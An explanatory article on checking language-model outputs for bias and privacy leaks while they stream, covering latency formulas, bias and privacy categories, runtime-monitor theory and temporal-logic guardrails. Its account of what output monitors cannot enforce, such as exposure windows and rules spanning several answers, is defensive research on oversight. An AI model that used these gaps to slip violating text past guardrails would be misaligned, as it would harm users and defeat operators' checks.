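# Real-time enforcement of fairness and privacy rules on language model outputs

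## How answers are generated, streamed and checked

Real-time enforcement of fairness and privacy rules means detecting and correcting biased or privacy-violating text while a language model is still producing it, before a reader sees it. A language model is a program that has learned from very large collections of text to continue a given text. In a chat product, that given text is the *prompt*, which consists of the user's request and any instructions and documents that the product's operator has added. A *guardrail* is a component outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs and can block or change them. What a guardrail can do, and when, depends largely on how the model generates an answer.

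### One token at a time

The model produces its answer in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. Write x for the prompt and y_1, y_2, y_3 and so on for the tokens of the answer. At step t the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability

p(y_t | x, y_1 ... y_(t−1))

that this token comes next, given the prompt and everything generated so far. The part generated so far, y_1 ... y_(t−1), is the *prefix*. The software picks one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, until a special token ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at all its steps.

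The probabilities begin as *logits*, scores that may be any number, positive or negative. If z_v is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the *temperature*, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the text so far is "The nurse said that", and only three tokens are in the running: "she" with logit 2, "he" with logit 1 and "they" with logit 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so a lower temperature favours the front-runner more heavily. Drawing a token at random according to these probabilities is called *sampling*, and it is why the same prompt can give different answers on different occasions. At temperature zero the software simply takes the token with the highest logit every time.

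The model chooses each new token based on all the tokens before it. Once "she" is in the text, "her" becomes likely later on and "his" unlikely, and ordinary generation never goes back to revise the choice. A small bias at one step can therefore affect a whole paragraph. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, call bias at a single step *local* bias. Their example is the difference between the likely next words after "The man was known for" and after "The woman was known for". They define *global* bias as a property of a longer stretch of text, such as its overall sentiment.

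### Streaming and its two delays

Tokens arrive one after another, so a product can show them as they come, which is called *streaming*. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) describes generation in two stages. The system first processes the entire prompt and generates the first token. It then generates one token per round, reusing stored intermediate results, and can send each token to the user immediately.

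Two measures describe how this feels to the user. *Time to first token* is the delay between a request and the first text the user sees, and *inter-token latency* is the average time between one token and the next. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), a comparison of two systems for running language models, gives formulas for both (its name for the second is time per output token). If the request goes out at time s and the n tokens of the answer arrive at times c_0, c_1 ... c_(n−1), then

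time to first token = c_0 − s

inter-token latency = (c_(n−1) − c_0) / (n − 1)

If the first token of a 201-token answer arrives after 0.5 seconds and the last after 4.5 seconds, the inter-token latency is 4 seconds divided by 200, or 20 milliseconds, which is 50 tokens a second. Streaming cuts the user's wait for the first text from 4.5 seconds to 0.5 seconds. The rest then arrives much faster than people read. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts typical reading speed at 6 tokens a second, and the SLINFER paper puts it closer to 4.

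Time to first token includes any time the request spends in a queue, so a slow start does not necessarily mean a slow model. Inter-token latency is an average, so it may barely change when a guardrail holds text back and then releases it in bursts, even though the reader sees the answer stall. Reasoning models generate a long working-out before the answer. For these models, *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) distinguishes the first token generated from the first token displayed, which is the only one that matters to someone waiting.

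### Three moments for a check

A guardrail can run on the prompt before generation starts, on the prefix while generation is under way, or on the complete answer.

A check on the prompt can stop a bad request before the model generates anything. But an ordinary prompt, such as a request to assess a résumé, can lead to a biased answer without containing any sign of it. A check on the complete answer has all the evidence, but it can't run until the model has finished generating. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice this creates for a streaming product. The product can hold the answer back until the check finishes and lose the speed of streaming, or it can show the tokens first and accept an *exposure window*, a period in which the user can see unchecked text.

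Commercial tools document the same trade-off. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, a guide for developers, warns that partial answers may be harder to evaluate than whole ones. Developers who request moderation scores with a streamed answer get them only after the full output has been generated. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes a guardrail that checks an answer in *chunks*, or groups of tokens, while generation continues. In its example configuration, a chunk is 200 tokens long, and tokens go to the user immediately while the guardrail collects them for checking. If a chunk fails, the guardrail sends an error message, but the objectionable text may already be on the screen, and NVIDIA leaves the application to handle it. At 50 tokens a second, the first tokens of such a chunk would have been visible for about four seconds before the check began.

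Checking an answer while it is being generated is faster than waiting for the full text, but less evidence is available. How much less depends on the rule, and some rules cannot be judged from a partial answer at all.

### What counts as bias

Two different things go by the name of bias in a model's answers, and they call for different checks.

The first is demeaning or stereotyped content within a single answer. For example, an assistant asked why a colleague missed a deadline might reply that people from her country are rarely punctual. Gallegos and colleagues group such cases under *representational harms*, which include slurs, stereotypes and the erasure of a group's experience. Anyone who reads this reply can see what is wrong with it without knowing what the assistant has told other people.

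Unequal treatment across people is harder to see because each answer can be harmless when read alone. Suppose an assistant is given the same résumé twice and advises Daniel to ask for a salary of 95,000 dollars but Danielle to ask for 91,000. Gallegos and colleagues use the term *allocational harms* for the uneven distribution of resources or opportunities. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds a separate heading, quality of service, for systems that work less well for some groups. The person treated unequally may be someone the model is asked to judge, or the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) found that the distribution of ChatGPT's responses shifts when only the user's name changes.

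Researchers have measured something close to the salary example. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and gave each one twelve identities, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, while keeping work history, education and skills fixed. Five models, most of them a few generations old, estimated a salary for every version while playing one of two recruiter roles. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions had the higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The versions also differed in gender-coded wording ("decisive" against "empathetic"), which explains part of the gap. Where the researchers could detect an effect of name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. For any single résumé the difference could go either way, so a reviewer reading the answers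 one at a time would have found nothing to object to.

*Group fairness* turns this concern into a rule. It requires that the rate of some outcome be similar across groups:

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

Here M(G) is the rate for group G, G′ is any other group, and ε is the largest gap the rule tolerates. If a screening tool recommends 30 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women for interview, it passes if ε is three percentage points and fails if ε is one. Gallegos and colleagues stress that the choice of outcome and tolerance is subjective. They also point out that a system can satisfy the rule for each group and still violate it for people who belong to two groups at once.

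*Counterfactual fairness* compares answers instead of rates. As used here, it requires that an answer stay the same in substance when only the person's group changes. Gallegos and colleagues call this requirement *invariance*. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) illustrates the idea with a user who switches the gender in a scenario and compares the responses. Some differences are appropriate, since a letter to Danielle should not open "Dear Daniel", and the right answer to some medical questions depends on sex.

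### What counts as a privacy violation

*Personal information*, often abbreviated PII, is text that identifies a person or reveals something about an identifiable person. Names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses are easy to recognize. A diagnosis is also personal information if the reader can work out whose it is.

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts privacy incidents by the route the information takes. In three of these routes, the information passes directly through the text of an answer.

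A model may repeat *memorised training data*. For example, when asked to complete an email signature, it can supply the real mobile number of a woman whose messages were in its training data. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested models from the open Pythia family by giving them the exact text that preceded 483 items of personal information in the original documents. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items word for word, and the smallest, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7 per cent. Mireshghallah and Li think the danger from the first, general stage of training is overrated and worry more about fine-tuning, the later training on smaller and often more sensitive collections. Their view is compatible with the Pythia results, since few users will type the exact words that preceded a stranger's phone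 number. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that models also make up realistic email addresses that never appeared in the training data, so a guardrail cannot tell from the output alone whether an address was leaked or invented.

A model may also disclose *data supplied in the prompt or in retrieved documents*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to write to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the letter mentions the user's treatment for depression, which the assistant had stored from an earlier conversation. The same sentence would be fine in a letter to the user's doctor. Mireshghallah and Li draw here on *contextual integrity*, the theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A guardrail that checks only for the word "depression" will treat both letters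 the same way and so get one of them wrong.

The remaining route is *inference of facts about a person*. Given a few anonymous posts about tram delays and evening prayers, a model might state that their author is a Muslim living in Leipzig. No document contained that statement, so there is nothing to match it against. Inference is not always unwelcome, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes it as central to personalisation as well as a privacy risk.

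Research has covered these routes very unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 48.4 per cent dealt with memorised training data, 5.8 per cent with inference and 2.0 per cent with leakage from the prompt or retrieved documents. Most of the rest dealt with the exposure of whole conversations, for instance when a provider is hacked, which checking answers cannot prevent.

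### What training leaves undone

An alternative to checking answers is to train the model not to produce bad ones, which helps, sometimes a great deal. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) penalised a model during fine-tuning whenever it gave a token markedly more probability than a second model trained on different records did. This brought memorisation close to the level of a model that had never been fine-tuned on the first model's records. Stopping training early, the more usual precaution, left some memorisation and helped least with rare and unpredictable details, which include most sensitive ones.

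But a model that had memorised nothing could still leak what is in its prompt. *CIMemories*, a benchmark of invented user profiles, gives a model tasks such as a loan application and counts the personal details it shares where they do not belong. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small open model had leaked about 26 per cent of such details at least once after 48 tasks, while a version with privacy training stayed below 5 per cent. The exact figures deserve some caution because *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the benchmark was released without labels. Other training can make leaks more likely. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned only to be more helpful may disclose an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

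Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to interview each candidate, yes or no. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured names common among white Americans by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of names common among Black Americans. Gao and colleagues suspect the shift comes from changes in how developers train models after the initial stage, but their experiment does not isolate the cause. One recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or gender, so equal rates on a test like this are attainable. However, an operator who switches models may get a different gap, possibly in the opposite direction.

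Training can make violations less likely, but it seldom eliminates them. If one answer in ten thousand contains a violation, a product that gives a million answers a day will give about a hundred answers with violations daily.

A check during generation examines the actual answer and can use facts that did not exist when the model was trained, such as which documents the user has supplied and who will receive the answer. An operator can change the check's rules in an afternoon without retraining the model. A bank, for example, might forbid the disclosure of account details. Because each token affects the ones after it, stopping a stereotype at its first word can also prevent the model from writing a paragraph based on it.

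Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested a control outside the model: rules on which stored facts about a user an assistant may retrieve. They found that the rules can reduce inappropriate disclosure but make the assistant less helpful. A check on the answer can also block acceptable text. If applied to one answer at a time, it would miss the salary gap that Keita and colleagues measured. A controller needs a record of earlier decisions to catch such a gap. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, accordingly treat fairness as a property of a whole sequence of decisions, to be tracked and corrected while the system runs.

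## Which rules can be checked while an answer is being written

A guardrail can enforce a ban on printing a customer's phone number by reading one answer, but enforcing equal treatment requires comparing several answers. Computer security researchers have a theory of such differences, developed for *monitors*, programs that intercept another program's actions, such as opening a file, and step in when an action would break a rule. The theory applies to language models if each token counts as an action and each answer as a *run*, a complete sequence of actions. A guardrail that works during generation is then a monitor, and it has limits that a better detector can't remove.

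### Watching and stopping

The simplest monitor watches a run and can do only one thing, which is to stop it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a monitor can enforce. He arrived at three conditions that a rule must meet:

- It applies to each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
- If a prefix breaks the rule, so does every continuation. The monitor cannot foresee the rest of the run, and the run may end at any moment, so it cannot let a bad prefix pass in the hope of a later repair.
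- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three is a *safety property*. In one line, for a run σ:

if σ breaks the rule, then some finite prefix of σ has no continuation that satisfies it

The rule "No phone number from this list appears" is a *safety property*, because once a listed number appears, nothing written later can undo the violation. The rule that an answer quoting a stereotype must go on to rebut it is a *liveness property*, which means that any unfinished answer can still be continued into one that satisfies the rule. For example, an answer might open with "Many people believe that women are worse drivers" and satisfy the rule only a few sentences later, when it gives accident figures that contradict the belief. A monitor that can only stop the answer must either stop it at the quotation, and cut off an answer that would have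 been acceptable, or let the quotation through and risk the answer ending before the rebuttal.

Schneider's result is an upper bound, so it leaves open which safety properties a monitor can enforce. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker answered this question in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They require enforcement to be *sound*, so that every output satisfies the rule, and *transparent*, so that outputs that already satisfied the rule are unchanged. Soundness alone would allow a useless guardrail that blanks every answer. Under both requirements, a monitor that can only stop the output enforces exactly those safety properties that an empty output satisfies and that a program can decide for every finite prefix.

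A program can decide without error whether a prefix contains a number from a list, but not whether it is demeaning. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to language model agents, which act through tools such as email and bank transfers. Its guarantees assume an *oracle*, an imaginary component that answers questions like "does this text contain personal information?" without mistakes. A real judge makes mistakes, so the operator must trade wrongly blocked actions against missed violations. Ray shows that for a single decision there is a best possible trade-off, which no wrapper or combination of judges working from the same information can beat.

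The theory also assumes that the monitor acts before anyone sees the action. A guardrail that shows tokens first and checks them afterwards, as in NVIDIA's example configuration, therefore doesn't enforce even a safety property and only limits how much text follows the violation.

### Holding text back

Ligatti and colleagues describe an *edit automaton*, a monitor that can also suppress actions and insert its own. In the driving example, it suppresses the tokens from the quotation onwards, stores them, and inserts them all once the rebuttal has arrived. If the answer ends without a rebuttal, the reader never sees the quotation. A monitor that can only stop the answer cannot enforce this rule.

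A monitor that can hold back output can enforce every *infinite renewal property* that a program can decide and an empty output satisfies. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. These properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues defined them for programs that may never stop, but they point out that where all runs are finite, every property is a renewal property. A chatbot's answer is always finite, if only because the operator caps its length. A guardrail that may hold back the whole answer can therefore enforce any rule about a single answer that a program can decide, as long as an empty answer satisfies it, but the user gets no streaming. A guardrail that releases text in chunks can enforce the rebuttal rule only when the rebuttal falls in the same chunk as the quotation.

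Holding an action back works only if the action has no effect until the monitor releases it. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether it should have sent it. Ray gives a similar case, the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation comes. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce the rule, and Ray proves that such gates enforce only safety properties. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't change this, though it can preserve more of the agent's usefulness.

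An application can erase a token from a user's screen, but the user may already have read it. A guardrail that releases each token immediately can therefore enforce only safety properties.

### Rules about more than one answer

*Execution Monitoring*, a set of lecture slides on Schneider's paper, contrasts two rules that sound alike. "No public output after secret input" concerns the order of events in one run. Checking "Public output does not depend on secret input" requires comparing runs that had different secrets, so this rule fails Schneider's first condition. A condition on a set of runs is called a *hyperproperty*, and several fairness and privacy rules are of this kind. The table sorts seven rules by the information needed to judge them.

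| Rule | What settles whether it holds | Kind of rule | What a guardrail can do during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier from this list appears | The prefix | Safety property of one answer | Stop before the identifier is complete |
| A rebuttal follows any quoted stereotype | The rest of the answer | Liveness property of one answer | Hold text until the rebuttal arrives |
| No account details before an identity check | The conversation so far | Safety property of a conversation | Stop, if it labels both events correctly |
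| A diagnosis goes only to people treating the patient | The prefix, the recipient and the purpose | Safety property, once the context is known | Stop, if the operator supplies the context |
| The answer would be the same for another name | Two runs | Hyperproperty | Generate the second run and compare |
| Acceptance rates are equal, within a tolerance | Many answers | Hyperproperty of single answers; property of the whole decision record | Keep a record and correct later decisions |
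| The output is differentially private | The probabilities of all possible outputs | Condition on a distribution | Nothing, by reading the text |

The rule about names has this form:

for all runs r and r′: if the prompts differ only in the person's name, the answers agree in substance

Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification*, explain that a monitor can prove a violation of such "for all" rules by finding two runs that disagree. It can't prove compliance, however many pairs agree, because the next pair may disagree. In a live product, when Danielle asks what salary to request, Daniel's run doesn't exist unless the guardrail generates it, which roughly doubles the computation. Counterfactual decoding, which a later section covers, makes this kind of comparison during generation. Because of sampling, the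 model might answer Danielle with 95,000 dollars today and 91,000 tomorrow, so a difference between her answer and Daniel's doesn't prove that the name caused it. To test for that, the operator has to set the temperature to zero or compare the probabilities of the answers.

Rules that combine "for every" with "there exists" are harder to check. Bonakdarpour and colleagues give the example of a scheduler, a program that decides which of several processes goes first. The scheduler is even-handed if, for every run, there is a possible run in which it breaks the ties the other way. A similar hiring rule would require that for every woman the system rejects, it could also have rejected an equally qualified man. A monitor that only watches can never confirm or refute such a rule, because the runs it has seen don't show whether the system could produce a missing counterpart. Bonakdarpour and colleagues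 propose giving the monitor a model of the system so it can work out which other runs are possible. Analysis tools can often build such a model for ordinary program code. For a language model, the practical substitute is to run it many times, which gives estimates rather than proofs.

Equal acceptance rates are easier to check than they look, provided that the guardrail keeps a record of decisions. The whole history then counts as one long run, and the gap between groups is a property of that run. If only the final gap matters, the rule still isn't a safety property, because later decisions can repair a violation. Suppose that a tool has recommended 30 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, and that the tolerance is one percentage point. The gap of two points breaks the rule. If the tool recommends the next three women, their rate rises to 31 out of 103, or 30.1 per cent, and the gap is within the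 tolerance again. An operator can make the rule a safety property by requiring the gap to stay within the tolerance at every step after, say, the two-hundredth decision. A controller may then have to override individual decisions to keep the rule. Shields, described later, are controllers that do this.

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system is likely to output. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ only in one person's records. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

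Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε bounds the privacy loss and is unrelated to the ε in the group fairness formula. The small number δ allows a slight excess over the bound. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one person's records can raise the probability of any output by at most 10.5 per cent relative to its original value.

Differential privacy cannot be checked from a single answer, because it is a property of the procedure that produces the answer. Suppose two assistants each report that a clinic has 12 patients with HIV. One copied the exact count, and the other added random noise to a count of 11 and got 12. The sentences are identical, but only the noisy procedure could be differentially private. Ligatti and colleagues mention a rule of the same type, that the cryptographic keys a program uses across all its runs must follow a uniform distribution, which cannot be checked from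 a single key. The section on steering generation away from personal information describes how a system can produce answers with this sort of guarantee. The guarantee covers only the dataset D, so a model trained with differential privacy can still repeat a phone number from the prompt.

### When the text lacks the evidence

The earlier example of the landlord's letter draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She holds that each social setting, such as medicine or employment, has its own norms for passing on information, and that a disclosure violates privacy when it departs from them. She calls the terms on which information passes the *transmission principle*, which covers the purpose of the exchange and whether the recipient must keep the information confidential.

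A hospital's assistant might write "Maria Keller has taken lithium for bipolar disorder since March" in a letter to the doctor who is taking over her treatment. The doctor receives this in confidence and needs it, since some common painkillers are risky with lithium, so leaving it out would be a mistake. Later the same assistant writes to Keller's employer to confirm her sick leave. Including the sentence in that letter would be a serious breach, even though the sender, the subject and the type of information are the same, because the employer needs only the dates of her absence.

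As with the landlord's letter, a guardrail that checks only the text must get one of the two cases wrong, however well it detects medical terms. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a mathematical study of which output rules a guardrail can decide exactly, defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. If Keller's sentence is in that set, the guardrail blocks the doctor's letter. If it is not, the employer learns her diagnosis.

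The operator can supply some of the missing context. One of Ray's example rules forbids an assistant from emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the recipient against the list before the model generates any text, although it still needs a fallible judge to spot the personal information. But checking the recipient isn't enough. If Keller asks the assistant to explain her condition to her manager because she wants different shifts, the rule would block her own request. It would also allow the assistant to send her diagnosis to an approved doctor who isn't involved in her care. In an ordinary chat product, the immediate recipient is the user, and the operator seldom knows where the user will paste the text.

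The difficulty largely goes away when the operator knows the recipient and the purpose. The rule "do not disclose a diagnosis to this recipient for this purpose" is then a safety property of the answer, so a guardrail can stop the text at the first words that break it.

### Conversations as traces

Some rules span several turns. A bank's assistant, for instance, must not reveal account details until the user has passed an identity check. *Temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, can express this. Recent work treats a conversation as a *trace*, a sequence of steps labelled with the facts that hold at each one, and checks the trace against a formula. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describe one such system, TemporalGuard. Its formulas refer only to the present and the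 past:

always (the assistant reveals account details → the user has passed the identity check)

A monitor can evaluate such a formula at every step without waiting for later turns.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, also use formulas about the future. In their system, TRAC, a labeller turns the text into facts, and after each step a monitor rewrites the formula to keep only what remains to be satisfied. The monitor reports whether the formula is satisfied, violated, or neither yet. Suppose the formula is "no account details until the identity check". The user asks for a balance and the assistant asks for a date of birth. The check is not complete and no details have been disclosed, so the formula stays the same. If the user then passes the check, the formula reduces to "true" and the verdict is "satisfied". If the assistant gives the balance first, the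 formula reduces to "false" and the violation is permanent. A step can be as short as a sentence, so the method also works within a single answer.

For a rule such as "a user who asks for deletion eventually gets a confirmation", the verdict can stay at "neither yet" indefinitely. *CaMeLoT* (2026) handles such rules by checking an agent's plan before the agent runs it. A formula can require, for example, that every possible execution of the plan reach a certain action.

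Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are always right if the labeller makes no mistakes. They tested it on logs of agents in three simulated settings: delivering packages, cooking, and doing science experiments. Language models that read the logs and looked for violations themselves did worse as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. When a model only labelled the events and the logic determined the verdict, even small models matched or beat frontier models acting as sole judges. This is good evidence for dividing the work this way, but it is weaker evidence for privacy rules, because "this sentence reveals a diagnosis" is harder to label correctly than "the package has arrived".

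A monitor of this kind can also act during generation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates rules such as "authenticate before accessing data" into logic and runs an automated solver while the model generates tokens. If an action doesn't comply, the system goes back and samples one that does.

Basic temporal logic handles only true and false values, so it cannot express rates, including a requirement that acceptance rates be equal. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of a bound on a system's false positive rate over a rolling window, which would require adding up events across many steps. They recommend richer languages that can count and average. Basic temporal logic also cannot refer to individuals. It treats "the user has passed the check" as a single fact, but a hospital needs a rule that covers every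 patient and every recipient. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) uses first-order temporal logic, which can express such rules. Finally, a formula in the basic logic describes one trace at a time, so the rule about another name needs an extension that can refer to several traces at once, such as HyperLTL, an existing logic that Bonakdarpour and colleagues use.

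### From a legal principle to a machine-checkable rule

A proof about a formula applies to the original rule only if the formula translates that rule correctly. Kekatos and colleagues warn that a mistranslated rule produces a wrong certificate that looks reliable, which they consider worse than having no certificate.

Some laws translate well. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, encode a Singapore statute that bans chewing gum on railway premises:

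InRailway(x) ⇒ not ChewGum(x)

Even here, the logic omits much of the law. The statute also covers attempts to chew, but attempts are mentioned only in the plain-English description of ChewGum, which a language model has to interpret. Adding the method to the models' own judgement raised the share of violations caught by 15.7 to 50.2 per cent, depending on the model. However, the gum ban concerns visible conduct regardless of purpose or justification, while data protection and discrimination law depend heavily on both.

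Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of processing it. Bonakdarpour and colleagues turn this principle of *data minimisation* into a formula for programs with several inputs. For any two values of an input, switching between them must change the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. A program that halves the bus fare from age 65 breaks this rule if it takes exact ages, because the ages 70 and 71 never lead to different fares. It should receive only whether the passenger is under 65.

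The formula defines "necessary" precisely but leaves out the purpose. If a lender sets interest rates by religion, religion changes the output and so counts as necessary. Bonakdarpour and colleagues limit the formula to data collection and deterministic programs. It would not work for a language model anyway, because almost any detail in a prompt, including Keller's diagnosis in a letter about sick leave, can change some word of the answer and would therefore count as necessary. The formula also combines "for all" with "there exists", so it is one of the rules that a monitor cannot check by observation.

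US employment law offers a rule that already contains a number. Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disadvantages one group much more than another. In guidelines issued in 1978, federal agencies said that they would generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of such an impact:

selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most successful group < 0.8

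A tool that selects 30 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.93 and passes. With rates of 10 and 7 per cent, the ratio is 0.7 and the tool fails, even though a group fairness rule that tolerates a gap of three percentage points would pass it. The agencies meant the ratio as a rule of thumb. They acknowledged that smaller differences could matter and that larger ones might not when the numbers were small. The ratio doesn't account for these qualifications, or for an employer's defence under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order cannot repeal Title VII, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it.

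A controller could satisfy the ratio by unlawful means. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. An employer would therefore break the law if its controller raised women's test scores until the ratio reached the 0.8 threshold.

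## How much time a check can take

The delay a check adds depends on how often the guardrail runs it and whether the model keeps generating while the check runs. With a check that takes 60 milliseconds, a user can wait less than a tenth of a second for the first text, or more than six seconds. An answer that would take six seconds without the check can still take about six seconds, or it can take 24.

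### The same check on different schedules

Let N be the number of tokens in an answer, g the inter-token latency, n the number of tokens in a chunk, M = N/n the number of chunks, and D the time one check takes. In this example, the answer is 300 tokens long, the model takes 20 milliseconds per token, each chunk is a 20-token sentence, and a check takes 60 milliseconds. All times count from the start of generation, so they exclude queueing and prompt processing.

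A *blocking* check pauses the model until the check finishes, while a *parallel* check runs as the model generates the next chunk. In both cases, the guardrail in this example releases text only after it has passed the check.

| Schedule | First text | In the example | Whole answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | g | 20 ms | N × g | 6 s |
| Every token, blocking | g + D | 80 ms | N × (g + D) | 24 s |
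| Every sentence, blocking | n × g + D | 460 ms | N × g + M × D | 6.9 s |
| Every sentence, parallel | n × g + D | 460 ms | N × g + (M − 1) × Δ + D | 6.06 s |
| Whole answer | N × g + D | 6.06 s | N × g + D | 6.06 s |

Here Δ = max(0, D − n × g) is how long a check keeps running after the next chunk has been generated. The formulas for the total time of the last three schedules come from *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks answers sentence by sentence.

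In the parallel schedule, the model finishes the first sentence at 400 milliseconds and starts the second. The guardrail checks the first sentence and releases it at 460 milliseconds, when the model is three tokens into the second. The second sentence is complete at 800 milliseconds and appears at 860, and so on. Only the last check adds to the total time, because the model has nothing left to generate while that check runs.

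This works as long as checking a chunk takes no longer than generating the next one:

D ≤ n × g

In the example, 60 milliseconds is well under 400. If the check took 500 milliseconds, each of the first fourteen checks would add 100 milliseconds, and the whole answer would take 7.9 seconds. Real sentences vary in length, so the condition can fail briefly. After a long sentence, the model might generate "Yes." in 40 milliseconds, and the guardrail would then start checking it 20 milliseconds late. The guardrail would catch up while the model generated the next long sentence.

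For a check on every token, the condition becomes D ≤ g, which a 60-millisecond check fails. Three copies of the guard taking turns could keep up. A single guard could instead check all the tokens that arrived during its previous check, which amounts to checking chunks of three tokens. Very fast methods are therefore better suited to checking every token, such as matching a fixed pattern or running a small classifier on the model's own activations.

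With a blocking check on every token, the answer takes 24 seconds to arrive. That is 12.5 tokens a second, about twice the typical reading speed of 6, so someone reading at an ordinary pace might not notice the delay. But a user who wants to copy a finished letter, or a program that needs the complete output, has to wait four times as long. The answer also occupies the model's hardware for longer, so the operator can serve fewer users.

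### Choosing the size of a chunk

After the first sentence appears, a reader needs about three seconds to read its 20 tokens, and the second sentence arrives in less than half a second. The wait for the first text is therefore usually what people notice. Suppose a product must show something within a time L after generation starts, and all chunks have the same length. Then

D ≤ n × g ≤ L − D

The left side prevents stalls and the right side keeps the first text on time. If L is one second and a check takes 60 milliseconds, a chunk can be 3 to 47 tokens long. Both requirements can be met only if D is at most L/2. At that limit, a check takes half a second and the only possible chunk size is 25 tokens.

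Within the permitted range, larger chunks give the guardrail more text to check. NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but NVIDIA warns that the guardrail may then miss violations that span two chunks. Both sizes are far above the 47 tokens in this example.

Chunk size also affects the exposure window of a product that shows text before checking it. If the check starts when a chunk is complete, the i-th token of the chunk is visible without a verdict for

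(n − i) × g + D

With 20-token sentences, the first token is on screen for 440 milliseconds before the guardrail finishes checking it, and the last for 60 milliseconds. The model keeps adding unchecked tokens to the screen during the check.

The first token of a 200-token chunk stays unchecked for about four seconds, and a person reading in order gets through about 24 tokens in that time. If the application deletes chunks that fail the check, a demeaning remark at token 150 may disappear before the reader reaches it, but the reader will already have seen one in the opening line. Deletion protects personal information less well, because a phone number is easy to notice anywhere in the chunk, and a program that receives the text can store the number before even a fast check finishes.

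### Shared guards, batching and network calls

The 60 milliseconds in the example are computing time on an idle machine. In a live service, the text also has to travel to the guard and may wait there behind other requests:

D = network time + waiting time + computing time

With 20-token sentences, all of this has to fit into 400 milliseconds, so 340 remain for the network and the queue.

Each stream in the example needs a 60-millisecond check every 400 milliseconds. A guard that handles one text at a time can therefore serve six streams, which take up 360 of every 400 milliseconds. If all six requests arrive together, the last check finishes after 360 milliseconds, which is still in time. A seventh stream brings the total to 420 milliseconds, so the guard slows down all the streams. Because sentence lengths vary, an operator would need to stay some way below the limit. Checking every token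 would require three guards for a single stream.

*Batching*, or processing several texts at once on the same chip, raises this capacity but slows each check. If a batch of eight texts takes 90 milliseconds, the guard could serve up to 35 streams instead of six. But a request that just misses one batch has to wait for it to finish before its own batch starts, so its verdict can take 180 milliseconds even when the queue is short.

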